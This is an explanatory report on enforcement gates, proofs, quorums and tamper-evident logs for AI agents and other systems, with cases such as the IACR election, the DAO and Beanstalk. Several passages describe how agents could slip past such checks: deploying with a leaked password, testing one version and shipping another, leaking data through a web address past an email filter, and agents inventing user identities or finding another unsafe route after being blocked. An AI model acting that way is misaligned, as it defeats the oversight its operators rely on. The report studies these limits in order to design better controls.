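The design meets the 1972 requirements only under certain conditions. If an engineer has left an old server password in a file that the agent can read, the agent can deploy without the hub's approval. The policy is short enough to test completely, but the hub also relies on the three services, which are much larger programs. The sample message from the test service contains no hash of the software, so there must be some other way to ensure that int-7f3a refers to the same version in the hub and the services. Otherwise, the agent could submit one version for testing and deploy another. The laboratory's release rule prevented this by having the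 testers sign the hash together with the score.

### A release that meets every condition and does harm

An electricity company asks its agent for a feature that automatically disconnects customers once a bill is 14 days overdue. The agent writes it well. The tests cover 94.2 per cent of the code and confirm that the disconnection order goes out on the fourteenth day, not the thirteenth. Two engineers approve the change with no comments unresolved, and the scan finds no vulnerabilities. The hub permits the release. In January the program cuts off a woman who needs a breathing machine at home and missed the bill because she had been in hospital for three weeks.

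Every attestation was true, and the program did what the company had asked. The policy's conditions concern the quality of the code, and none mentions customers. The coverage figure measures how much of the code the tests ran, not whether they checked for the right result. For example, a test that checks for a disconnection on day 14, regardless of who lives at the address, will pass.

Salfeld-Nebgen lists two limits of the gate besides untrue facts, bad policies, overlooked actions and harmful plans split into permitted steps. First, a fact may change before the action takes place. For example, a scan signed at 12:00 stays valid until 12:05 even if somebody reports a serious vulnerability at 12:03. Second, the gate does not check which steps the agent took to reach it, which matters when a protocol prescribes their order. Salfeld-Nebgen adds that collecting several attestations for each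 action takes time, so the method suits rare and serious actions better than frequent routine ones.

Salfeld-Nebgen recommends human review for unusual cases. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes software that does not carry out certain decisions until a person has approved them. Seck tested it on 11 appeals about medical treatments that need an insurer's approval in advance. The paper reports ten correct answers, which implies one error, but its abstract describes two, both of which the system held for a person. Two simpler agents made five and six errors without alerting anybody. Eleven cases chosen by the system's own author cannot establish how often the system would catch its mistakes. The electricity company could likewise hold every disconnection until an employee had phoned the customer, but somebody would first have to realise that disconnections are dangerous.

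### Which rules a gate can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced by any check of this kind, however well built. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examined monitors that follow one run of a system step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule.

Such a monitor has only the steps taken so far, and three things follow. It must judge the run by itself, without comparing it with other runs. It cannot allow a violation in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the run might end before they come. And it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider showed that any rule enforceable under these conditions is a safety property. This means that whenever a run breaks the rule, some finite beginning of the run has already broken it beyond repair. If Γ is the set of permitted runs and σ is a run with the steps *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on, then

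σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an *i* such that *s*₁*s*₂…*s*ᵢτ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ.

"Safety" is a technical term here, so a rule can be a safety property without protecting anyone. For example, "No fire alarm may ever sound" is a safety property, even though following it could endanger people.

Four rules that an organisation might adopt show where the boundary lies:

- Nobody deploys software before two people have approved it.
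- The office eventually answers every appeal.
- The office treats like cases alike.
- People end up better off.

A gate can enforce a rule requiring two approvals before deployment by counting approvals and blocking deployment until the count reaches 2. If the agent deploys when only Ann has approved, it breaks the rule, and a later approval from Ben cannot change that, so the gate has to stop the run before the agent deploys. The gate's designer must also identify every action that counts as deploying. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, and warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some deeply buried.

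If a rule requires only that an office eventually answer every appeal, no finite record can prove a violation, because the office may still answer an appeal that has waited nine years. A deadline makes the rule checkable. If the limit is 30 days and a woman appealed on 1 March, a record with no answer by the end of 31 March proves a violation that no later answer can undo.

But a gate still cannot prevent that violation, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider observes that a limit counted in the system's own steps would be enforceable. For example, if the office agreed to decide at most 50 other cases while an appeal is waiting, a gate could block the fifty-first. Even so, the office could stop work and leave the appeal unanswered. Similarly, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

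A check that examines each decision separately can't detect unequal treatment of similar cases. Suppose a caseworker may grant or refuse a hardship payment, and grants one to Ms Adams but refuses one to Ms Brown, who has the same income, rent and number of children. Each file is in order, and the unequal treatment appears only when somebody compares them. A gate that stored every earlier decision could make the comparison and block the refusal, but somebody would have to define which differences between cases count. If the payment to Ms Adams was a mistake, the gate would also force the office to repeat it.

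It is harder still to check whether the office would have paid Ms Brown if her surname were different, because there is no record of a case that never took place. Schneider makes this point about rules against leaking secrets. Whether a message gives away a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different.

The office could deal with this in two ways. If a program makes the decisions, an analyst can examine the program, as in Kroll and colleagues' proof that a decision would have been the same for a taxpayer of the other sex. Or the office could adopt a stricter rule that guarantees equal treatment, such as paying everyone with an income below £1,000 a month and nobody else. A gate can check each payment against that rule separately, but the caseworker can no longer help a man who earns £1,010 and has a sick child.

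The record shows that the office paid Ms Adams £200 on Tuesday. Whether the payment left her better off depends on events outside the record, such as whether she kept her flat, and on what would have happened without the money. The office could ask her a year later and file her answer, but the gate had to allow or block the payment on Tuesday. The gate could have enforced a substitute rule, such as a minimum payment, but people would still have to judge whether the minimum does her any good, and they may disagree about what counts as good.

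A gate can also satisfy a safety property by refusing everything. For example, a gate that blocks every software deployment satisfies the rule that no software is deployed without two approvals. Schneider mentions this extreme to show that a stricter rule than necessary can have serious drawbacks. A report that a gate had no violations is therefore incomplete without a figure for the legitimate work it blocked.

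A gate cannot enforce every rule that is a safety property, as the 30-day deadline shows. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, later corrected problems in the earlier work and described the enforceable rules more precisely.

### Holding an action back

A gate that can only allow or refuse an action must do so immediately. *Kairos* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that can also hold an action and release it later, which lets it enforce more rules. Suppose an agent has to move £500 between two accounts, and a rule requires it to complete both halves of the transfer or neither. An ordinary gate must allow or refuse the withdrawal before there is any evidence that a deposit will follow. The gate in *Kairos* can hold the withdrawal until the agent requests the deposit, then release both. When an agent changes files, the gate can apply the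 changes to a copy that only the agent sees, and later adopt or discard the copy. If the gate ultimately refuses an action, it has to tell the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the action had taken place.

Some rules also require the gate to trace an action's history. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a gate whose rules can depend on which approvals preceded an action and which exchange between agents led to it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the most practical monitors guarantee only the next step or a short series of steps, and that no current system reliably extends safety from individual actions to whole tasks at scale. It describes agents that made up user identities to get past an authentication check, and others that found another unsafe route after a monitor blocked the first.

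*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) measured cases in which gates that block actions raised the share of tasks agents finished correctly. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong customer's booking may be unable to restore it. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still find the right booking.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

All these gates judge an action when an agent proposes it. To approve the agent's program in advance instead, a company would have to determine whether the program will ever break the rule. *The Two Boundaries* uses a theorem that Rice published in 1953 to argue that this is impossible in general.

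According to *Rice's Theorem*, an explanation on the Alignment Forum, no general procedure can determine for every program whether the function it computes has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all such functions have or none do. Suppose, for example, that a checker could always determine whether a program will ever delete the customer database. For any program *P*, one could build a new program that runs *P* on an isolated copy of the system and deletes the real database if and only if *P* finishes. Checking the new program would then show whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

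*The Two Boundaries* proposes separating calculation from effects. The agent's program may calculate anything, but it cannot send an email or change a database itself. To do either, it must issue a directive, a structured request such as "send this text to this address". A fixed component reads the directive, checks whether the program has permission for that kind of request, and either carries it out or refuses. The check always reaches an answer because it looks up permissions and does not have to predict what the program will do.

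The paper's title refers to two boundaries, one around what a system can do and one around what its rules cover. In the paper's example, an agent can send email, query a database and open web pages, but a filter inspects only the emails. The agent puts confidential data into a web address and opens it, so the data leave without passing through the filter. If every effect required a directive, the request to open the page would also have to pass the gate.

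The paper calculates what happens when a monitor covers 99 per cent of the routes. The chance that at least one of *n* independent actions escapes it is

1 − 0.99^*n*,

which is 63 per cent after 100 actions. The formula assumes that each action falls on an uncovered route by chance. A careful agent that keeps to the ordinary routes would do better than that, and an agent looking for the gap could use it on the first attempt.

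Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but it allows one that approves many useful programs and rejects any it cannot judge. It also allows a filter that reads each email before it goes out, though such a filter will make mistakes because nobody has an exact definition of a harmful email. *The Two Boundaries* concedes that the theorem does not always apply to programs in restricted languages, and that several layers of imperfect checks can be safe enough for many uses.

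The directive is easier to judge because the gate checks only whether the program may open web pages, not whether the web address contains somebody's medical history. Preventing the leak in the example would require forbidding the browser, restricting it to approved sites or finding a way to recognise confidential data inside an address, which is the kind of problem the design was meant to avoid.

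### What the machine-checked proofs establish

*Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) reports 454 theorems about this design, proved in about 12,000 lines of Rocq, a proof-checking language similar to Lean. In the mathematical model, the gate wraps around a component *h* that carries out directives. When a directive *d* arrives, the wrapped component runs its checks. If they all pass, it carries out *h*(*d*), records the event and returns the result. If any check fails, it enters an endless loop and produces nothing.

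One theorem shows that, for every program and every *h*, no effect takes place unless the checks have come first. This proves, for the model, the 1972 requirement that every attempt pass through the mechanism. Another theorem shows that if all the checks pass, the program gives the same results as it would without the gate. Installing such a gate would therefore not change a company's permitted work.

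The theorems hold however good or bad the checks are, even for a gate that approves every request, because they establish only that the gate checks each action before it takes effect. A program whose request is refused hangs, so it can never return a wrong result, but it may never return a needed one. Hanging is harmless in a program that drafts emails but dangerous in one that controls a hospital pump.

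The proofs also assume that programs can cause effects only through directives, and McCann covers how to enforce this in a separate paper. The trusted base includes the software that runs the design on a real computer, the library used to model programs, and Rocq. McCann compared the software with a verified specification on more than 70,000 random sequences of directives and found no disagreement. Like FlashProve's test proofs, this is better evidence that the software is free of common mistakes than that it would withstand a deliberate attack. The paper presents its theorems as statements about an abstract design, not about the finished program.

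*The Two Boundaries* acknowledges that most agent software mixes calculation with effects, so developers would have to rebuild it to use this design. Anderson's panel had similarly concluded that later additions were unlikely to make the Air Force's computers secure.

### The tests of Aegis

The proofs concern a model, so they don't show how a gate affects an agent's behaviour in use. *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) reports tests of a gate called Aegis. When the agent starts, Aegis ties a signed written policy to the machine's identity and to the public key of the system's founder. One component then compares each proposed output with the policy, a second controls the only route by which outputs can leave, and a third keeps a log of linked entries. Each permitted output comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it complied with the policy. If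 the system confirms a violation or detects a change to the policy, it shuts itself down, and no administrator can override the shutdown.

In 100 trials, Mazzocchetti altered the policy's hash while the system was running. The check that detected the change took a median of 238 milliseconds. In ordinary use, Aegis added a median of 9.4 milliseconds to each output. Since every output also needs a verified proof, 9.4 milliseconds is surprisingly low compared with 238, and the paper does not explain the difference.

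The main comparison set an agent under Aegis against an agent without a gate on matched tasks:

| | With Aegis | Without a gate |
|---|---|---|
| "Alignment retention" | 98.2% | 65.7% |
| Episodes in which controls blocked the output | 12.3% | 0% |
| Episodes needed to return to stable operation after a disturbance | 2.3 | 7.1 |

"Alignment retention" is the share of episodes in which the agent's published behaviour stayed within the written policy. It does not measure whether the behaviour was good. If the electricity company's policy permitted disconnection after 14 days, cutting off the woman with the breathing machine would count as aligned. The agent also does not have to finish its task, so a gate that blocked every output would presumably score 100 per cent.

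The gate was also probably not the only cause of the difference in scores. The two scores are 32.5 percentage points apart, but Aegis blocked an output in only 12.3 per cent of episodes. If the two agents had otherwise behaved alike, blocking could have improved the score by at most 12.3 points. At least 20 points must have another cause, most likely a difference between the agents themselves. Mazzocchetti describes the ungated one as "stateless", meaning it kept no memory from one task to the next. A better test would run the same agent with the gate on and off.

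Even with Aegis, 1.8 per cent of episodes ended outside the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that its proofs rule out such behaviour. Finding the cause would require the records of those episodes and the program that judged them. The tests were internal, the code is closed, and Mazzocchetti founded the company behind Aegis and owns the rights to it. The paper discloses all of this, presents its results as evidence of feasibility under controlled conditions, and calls for independent tests, including some with prompts written to defeat the gate.

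## Shared approval, permanent records and votes carried out by code

The laboratory's release gate opened only after two officers had signed. Requiring more than one signature guards against a single dishonest officer, but one officer who loses her key can then delay a release. Whoever writes such a rule has to choose a quorum, the number of people in a fixed group who must approve an action.

### How many key holders should have to agree

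Engineers describe a quorum as *t* of *n*. In the simplest version, the software has a list of *n* public keys and acts once *t* different keys have signed the same request.

Decrypting a file requires a single secret key, so designers divide that key into shares. For a 2-of-3 rule, the secret can be the starting height of a straight line. If the line starts at 4 and rises by 3 at each step, the three holders receive its heights after one, two and three steps, which are 7, 10 and 13. The holders of 7 and 10 can work out that the line rises by 3, then subtract 3 from 7 to recover the secret. Someone who knows only the 7 can't determine the secret, because a line from any starting height could reach 7 after one step. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so the size of a share gives no hint, and they replace the line with a curve when more than two holders must agree.

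Suppose each of three holders independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing their key. A 3-of-3 rule works only if all of them keep theirs, so lost keys block it with probability 1 − 0.98³ = 0.059. They block a 2-of-3 rule only if at least two holders lose their keys, which has probability 3 · 0.02² · 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012. In general, if each holder loses a key with probability *q*, the chance of a blocked decision is

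Σ C(*n*, *k*) · *q*^*k* · (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = *n* − *t* + 1 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* holders out of *n*.

Now suppose that nobody loses a key, but each holder has a 2 per cent chance of being corrupt. Any *t* corrupt holders can approve whatever they like, so the same sum applies, starting from *k* = *t*. The probability of this is 0.000008 under the 3-of-3 rule, where all three must be corrupt, and 0.0012 under the 2-of-3 rule, where two are enough.

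| Rule | Chance that lost keys block a decision | Chance that corrupt holders can approve alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.000008 | 0.059 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.059 | 0.000008 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |

With three holders, requiring more signatures increases protection against theft but reduces protection against loss. Adding two more holders improves both, but the organisation then has to find five suitable people and reach three of them in an emergency. A corrupt holder can also refuse to sign, which amounts to a veto under a 3-of-3 rule.

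These figures depend on the holders failing independently. If all of them use the same model of key device, and there is a 1 in 200 chance that a fault wipes every device of that model, the chance of a blocked decision is at least 0.005 under any of these rules, which is four times the figure for 2 of 3.

### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, used a 3-of-3 rule in its 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the key, and all three had to take part to decrypt the result. According to IACR's election notice (2025), members voted between 13 October and 14 November for a president, three other officers and three directors. They voted through Helios, an online system that lets outsiders verify the count.

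One of the three trustees lost their secret number. In a statement published on 21 November, IACR (2025) called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and announced that nobody could recover the tally. The key in such a system is in effect the sum of the trustees' secret numbers. If two of the numbers are 3 and 4 and the third is unknown, the sum could be anything, so the other two trustees could not decrypt even part of the result. The election's public page showed that two trustees had supplied their share of the decryption and one had not, but members had to rely on the association's account of why the share was missing.

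The association declared the election void and began a new one the same day, with the same candidates. It announced a written procedure for trustees and a change to a 2-of-3 rule. Moti Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the association's president, replaced him.

The new rule lets two trustees determine the outcome or read individual votes without the third, which IACR had required all three shares to prevent. If the 2 per cent figures applied, the chance of an election that nobody could count would fall by a factor of about 50, while the chance that corrupt trustees could read the ballots would rise by a factor of about 150. That trade-off seems sensible for a society whose members know the trustees, but a country might reasonably refuse it if the governing party appoints two of the three.

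A quorum also makes it harder to assign blame. Künnemann and colleagues, who repaired the tax office's scheme, hold a group responsible for a violation if its members' misconduct was enough to cause it and no smaller part of the group would have been enough. If two holders pool their shares to expose a secret under a 2-of-3 rule, neither could have exposed it alone, so under this definition they are jointly responsible.

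The researchers also give a harder example. A doctor can open another doctor's patient file on a hospital's computer either by signing an exceptional request or by having the chief of medicine approve a request. A doctor and the chief abuse the second route together. A judge who asked only what the doctor could have done would blame the doctor alone, because he could have used the first route without the chief. To reach the verdict most people would expect, the judge has to compare what happened only with cases in which the request took the same route.

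### Detecting changes to a record

Judges of this kind need a reliable record, and the person who keeps the record may be the one under suspicion. One remedy is to link the entries in a chain. Each entry *e* comes with a hash that also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ).

If an engineer at the laboratory alters entry 400 in a log of 1,000, the hash of that entry changes, and so does every later hash. He can quickly recalculate them all, so the chain reveals the change only if somebody else recorded the latest hash beforehand.

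Checking one entry in a chain means recalculating every link after it, which is slow in a log with a million entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash called the root remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, an experimental internet specification, use a log with seven entries as an example. If *h*₁ to *h*₇ are the hashes of the entries, the tree is:

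- *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄) and *h*₅₆ = *H*(*h*₅, *h*₆)
- *h*₁₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄) and *h*₅₇ = *H*(*h*₅₆, *h*₇)
- root = *H*(*h*₁₄, *h*₅₇)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 4, the operator supplies *h*₃, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₇. The reader hashes the entry to get *h*₄, combines it with *h*₃ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂ to get *h*₁₄, and combines the result with *h*₅₇. If the final hash equals the published root, the entry is in the log. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes. The specification uses different prefixes for entries and pairs of hashes so that nobody can present a pair of hashes as an entry.

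A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had three entries, which was *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃). The operator now supplies *h*₃, *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₇. The reader recalculates the old root from *h*₁₂ and *h*₃, and calculates the new root from all four hashes. Since the same *h*₁₂ and *h*₃ appear in both, the first three entries have not changed. A proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes.

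Neither proof reveals an event that nobody entered, such as an employee walking out with a copy of the model.

The operator can also keep two logs. It could show the regulator a version in which entry 5 is a refused release, and the laboratory's directors one in which the release went ahead. Each version has its own root, and every proof within it passes, so the regulator and the directors will discover the deception only if they compare roots. Laurie and colleagues leave methods for such comparisons outside their specification and conclude that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party.

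### Certificate Transparency

Laurie and colleagues specified Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that protects connections to websites. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to the bank's web address. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements after checking that the applicant controls the address. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Anyone holding one could impersonate the website it named to browsers that trusted DigiNotar.

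The system now works in five steps, as *cas are issuing broken certificates again* explains.

1. The authority writes a draft that contains the details of the certificate.
2. It sends the draft to several public logs.
3. Each log's server returns a signed receipt.
4. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate.
5. The browser refuses to load the website unless the certificate has receipts from enough recognised logs.

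This combines a gate with a log. The browser automatically checks that the certificate has receipts, but it cannot check whether the bank requested the certificate. The bank has to do that itself by watching the logs for certificates that name its address. If a log's server issues a receipt and its operator then leaves the certificate out of the log, the receipt is evidence against the operator. Authorities issue billions of certificates a year, but proving that a log with a billion entries includes a given certificate takes only about 30 hashes.

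Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, operates some of the logs and runs a service that warns customers about unauthorised certificates. It also runs a public directory service at the address 1.1.1.1, which computers use to find websites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until outsiders raised the alarm in September 2025, about 18 months after the first was issued.

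Cloudflare blames three faults of its own. Its warning system ignored certificates for numerical addresses, the company lacked good filters for the huge number of legitimate certificates, and it had not switched on warnings for all its addresses because the system produced too many irrelevant ones. Its staff then misjudged the first two reports from outsiders. The company found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and several major browsers did not trust Fina. Fina said it had been running internal tests and had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

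The discovery also depended on luck. Browsers require receipts showing that a certificate was logged, but most programs that use directory services do not, so Fina could have issued certificates that worked in those programs without logging them. Fina even said that the certificates appeared in the logs because of its error. Cloudflare replied that Fina was right to publish the certificates but wrong to sign them.

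### Receipts for what an agent did

AI agents often act for people who are not watching, and two designs from 2026 apply signatures and logs to these actions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a gate that issues a signed "governance receipt" for each decision. It checks three sets of rules: the agent's permissions, a "constitution" signed by the agent's owner, and a contract that describes what an action does on the website where the agent would carry it out.

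When several sets of rules apply to an action, the strictest one governs. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to £500, the owner's constitution requires a manager's consent above £200, and the payment site allows refunds but lists them as irreversible. If a customer asks for £300, the permissions and the site allow the refund, but under the constitution the agent must wait until the manager consents. The manager's consent would not permit a £600 refund, because one authority cannot extend the limits set by another.

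The receipt contains the proposed action, the versions of the three sets of rules, each set's verdict, the outcome, and signatures from the agent and the gate. It also includes a hash of the constitution, so the owner cannot later substitute a stricter version and claim that the agent ignored it. An auditor can run the same action through the same rules and check that the verdict matches.

The auditor still relies on the information in the receipt, which may be false. Kaul and colleagues define a successful attack as one that makes an agent take a permitted action that its owner did not intend. But they exclude attacks that plant hidden instructions in the text an agent reads, an obvious way to mislead it. They also assume that nobody has stolen the signing keys and that a tamper-evident log already holds the receipts. The design therefore has the same problems with omitted entries and inconsistent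 versions as the log it depends on.

### Signed human decisions

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes an agent that has stopped because its behaviour drifted too far from its approved baseline. The agent may not restart itself, but a registered person can let it resume, refuse, or change the baseline.

In Fernandez's record of that decision, the system supplies the evidence, which includes the time, the cause of the halt, a measure of the drift, a unique event number and a hash of the agent's recent activity. The person adds the decision, its scope and a reason, and signs the whole record. The system therefore cannot invent an approval, and the person cannot alter the evidence unnoticed. The event number prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. For serious decisions, the organisation can require signatures from *k* of *n* people on the same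 record.

In tests on 200 signed records, the checking program detected all nine kinds of tampering tested. It also rejected all 2,000 attempts to pass a two-signature rule with one stolen key, though this shows little more than that the program counts signatures correctly. Fernandez acknowledges that the record cannot stop a registered person from signing a malicious decision. The record shows whose key was used, so if a key is stolen, it points to the victim of the theft.

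A signature proves that someone used a person's key to approve a record, and perhaps that the person approved it herself, but not that she understood it. The officer who restarts the agent signs an unreadable hash of its activity and a summary from a system that has just failed. The reason she gives might be a carefully written page or a single word. An organisation that wants informed decisions has to give her the full activity log, time to study it and the freedom to refuse, and the signature doesn't record whether it did.

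On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though several people had to approve each transfer from the wallet that held the money. The thieves, whom the FBI later linked to North Korea, had tampered with the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer, but the signers' devices signed an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet. The signatures were genuine, and the required number of people had signed. Adding more signers would not have helped if they had relied on the same page.

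### When the program carries out the vote

In all these cases, a person or company stood between the approval and its effects, and could at least notice that something was wrong. Some blockchain organisations have removed that intermediary. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program those computers run exactly as written. The contract can hold an organisation's money and pay it out as soon as a vote passes.

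Voters in these organisations usually get one vote per token, and anyone can buy tokens. *SoK* (Kiayias and Lazos, 2022) compared the governance of ten blockchain systems against seven properties, including who may vote, whether voters can check the count and whether they bear responsibility for their choices. No system satisfied most of the properties. Most of the systems cannot apply the rule of one person, one vote because an account need not correspond to one person. An exchange may also control the votes attached to its customers' tokens.

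One proposal, quadratic voting, charges each voter the square of the number of votes they cast, so ten votes cost 100 units instead of ten. This reduces the advantage of wealth only if the system can tell when several accounts belong to the same person. Otherwise, a rich voter can open ten accounts and cast one vote from each, paying only ten units in total.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. It opened on the Ethereum blockchain in spring 2016 and raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Token holders would vote on projects, and the fund's smart contract would pay the winners. A holder who disliked the majority's choices could "split" from the fund and move her share into a new one.

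The contract paid a departing holder before reducing the holder's balance. If the recipient was a program, it could respond to the payment by requesting another exit while its balance was still unchanged. A program with a share of 10 ether could take out 300 by nesting thirty requests. On 17 June an attacker used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million and close to a third of the fund, into a new fund that he controlled. He didn't need a majority, because any holder could use the exit.

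An open letter in the attacker's name claimed that he had simply used a feature of the contract. The DAO's published terms gave this claim some support because they gave the code precedence over any description of it. On that reading, investors had agreed to whatever the program did. But the feature was meant to return each holder's own share, and investors who had read the description had no reason to think they were offering a third of the fund to anyone who found a programming error. If the description is the rule, the attacker broke it, and the code failed to implement it correctly.

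The contract locked the money in a new fund for about four weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to act. On 20 July most of them adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. Others believed that nobody should reverse valid transactions and continued the old record as Ethereum Classic.

Kiayias and Lazos point out that such a division splits engineers and computing resources between two systems and can leave each less secure. In later attacks on Ethereum Classic, someone gathered most of its computing power, which is enough to rewrite recent entries. So a blockchain's permanence also depends on what the people who run it choose to do.

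### Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar. Its contract let depositors vote on changes. An emergency procedure carried out a proposal after only one day if two thirds of the votes supported it.

In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to send him the deposits, then waited a day. He needed two thirds of the votes. If the other depositors have *V* votes and he acquires *L*, his share is *L*/(*L* + *V*), which reaches two thirds when *L* = 2*V*, so he had to deposit about twice as much as everyone else combined. He used a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. If the repayment fails, the computers cancel the whole transaction, so lenders ask for no collateral. On 17 April he borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it, voted, carried out the proposal, took the money and repaid the loan, all in one transaction that took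 seconds.

Beanstalk put the loss at about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half. Kiayias and Lazos conclude that the "voting mechanism worked well" but that the weights did not reflect the community. On their account, the contract counted the votes correctly and the fault lay in the rule about who could vote. The attacker could reply that the contract never required voters to keep their deposits for more than an instant. The depositors had accepted that contract, but they had not agreed to give their savings to someone who was a member for a few seconds, and most people would call this theft.

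The developers stopped the contract and offered the attacker a tenth of the money if he returned the rest, but he did not return it. When Beanstalk reopened in August, a group of key holders, rather than the contract, carried out the results of votes. They could refuse another proposal like the attacker's, but they could also refuse a legitimate one or lose their keys, so the depositors again faced the trade-off between *t* and *n*.

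### Compound's Proposal 289

Compound, a lending service, had better protection against flash loans. It counted only tokens that voters held when voting opened, and it imposed a waiting period before a successful proposal took effect, a safeguard that Kiayias and Lazos mention. Nobody can keep a flash loan open that long. These rules do not stop someone who buys tokens and keeps them.

In July 2024 a large investor known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys proposed that Compound move 499,000 of its tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had set up. Two earlier attempts had not gone through. Proposal 289 passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636, or 51.8 per cent. The votes in favour represented about 7 per cent of all Compound tokens.

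Critics called this an attack on the treasury by a small group that had accumulated votes to benefit itself. Humpy's side answered that the proposal would earn a return on idle tokens and had won under the published rules. Theft is harder to establish than at Beanstalk because the buyers paid for their tokens and carried the risk of owning them, the proposal was public, and opponents had days to vote. "Capture" fits better, because the complaint is that a minority of owners used the others' apathy to gain control over common property. Company law often limits such conduct by controlling shareholders, but Compound's contract did not. Whether winning a vote makes such a decision right is a question for political philosophy.

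The two sides settled the dispute by negotiation. Within two days, before the transfer took effect, Humpy agreed to cancel it, and Compound's supporters proposed paying part of the service's income to people who locked up their tokens. No condition in the contract had failed, but the waiting period gave the two sides time to bargain.

### A court considers the argument

An American court considered a similar defence in the case of Avraham Eisenberg. In October 2022 he drove up the price of a token on Mango Markets, an automated trading service, and borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings. Mango's token holders then voted for a settlement in which he returned about $67 million and kept the rest.

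The vote did not bind prosecutors, and a jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of fraud and market manipulation. In May 2025 a federal judge overturned the convictions. He found that prosecutors had brought two of the charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of the third, wire fraud, because prosecutors had not proved that Eisenberg made a false statement to the service, which lent automatically and had no rule against what he did. The ruling comes close to accepting "the program allowed it" as a defence, but only to a charge that depends on deceit. The judge did not have to decide whether Eisenberg had a right to the money, or whether the token holders could give away the deposits of customers who had voted against the settlement.

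## Turning a norm into a checkable rule and feeding it true facts

Mango's program let Eisenberg borrow against inflated tokens because nobody had written a rule against it. Before a gate, a proof or a contract can apply a rule, people have to turn what they want into exact conditions and supply the facts those conditions refer to. If they make a mistake in either, every later check can pass and the result will still be wrong.

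### From "no unreasonable risk" to a number

Suppose a law forbids the laboratory described at the start of this report from releasing any model that poses an "unreasonable risk to the public". By the time the publishing software runs, that phrase has become the condition *s* < 5.

"Unreasonable" calls for a comparison. A risk may be reasonable if the model does a great deal of good, or if preventing the harm would cost too much. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand put part of this comparison into a formula. Someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

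*B* < *P* · *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it and *L* is the loss the accident would cause. If a safety filter costs £2 million and would prevent an attack that does £500 million of damage, everything depends on *P*. At 1 per cent the expected loss is £5 million, and leaving out the filter is unreasonable. At 0.1 per cent it is £500,000, and the laboratory may leave it out. Nobody knows which figure is right, and the formula does not settle whether a company's profit can justify a risk to strangers.

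The managers therefore write a policy that their staff can act on: "We do not release models that give substantial help to computer criminals." This policy covers only one of the dangers and leaves out the others, including leaked home addresses. It also leaves out the comparison between the dangers and the model's benefits.

The engineers replace "substantial help" with the share of useful answers in a test and set the limit at 5 per cent. An answer that helps someone deface a school's website now counts the same as one that helps someone shut off a city's water.

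The testers then produce the number by choosing the 1,000 requests and deciding which answers are useful. A grader who counts only programs that work without changes finds 31, so the model passes at 3.1 per cent. A grader who counts any answer that would save an attacker a day's work might find 58, and the model would fail. Chance also affects the result, since 31 useful answers in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 4 per cent.

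The laboratory had to make choices like these because software needs a definite condition. Unlike the publishing software, a judge applying the original law could consider everything the number leaves out.

### When several people translate the same law

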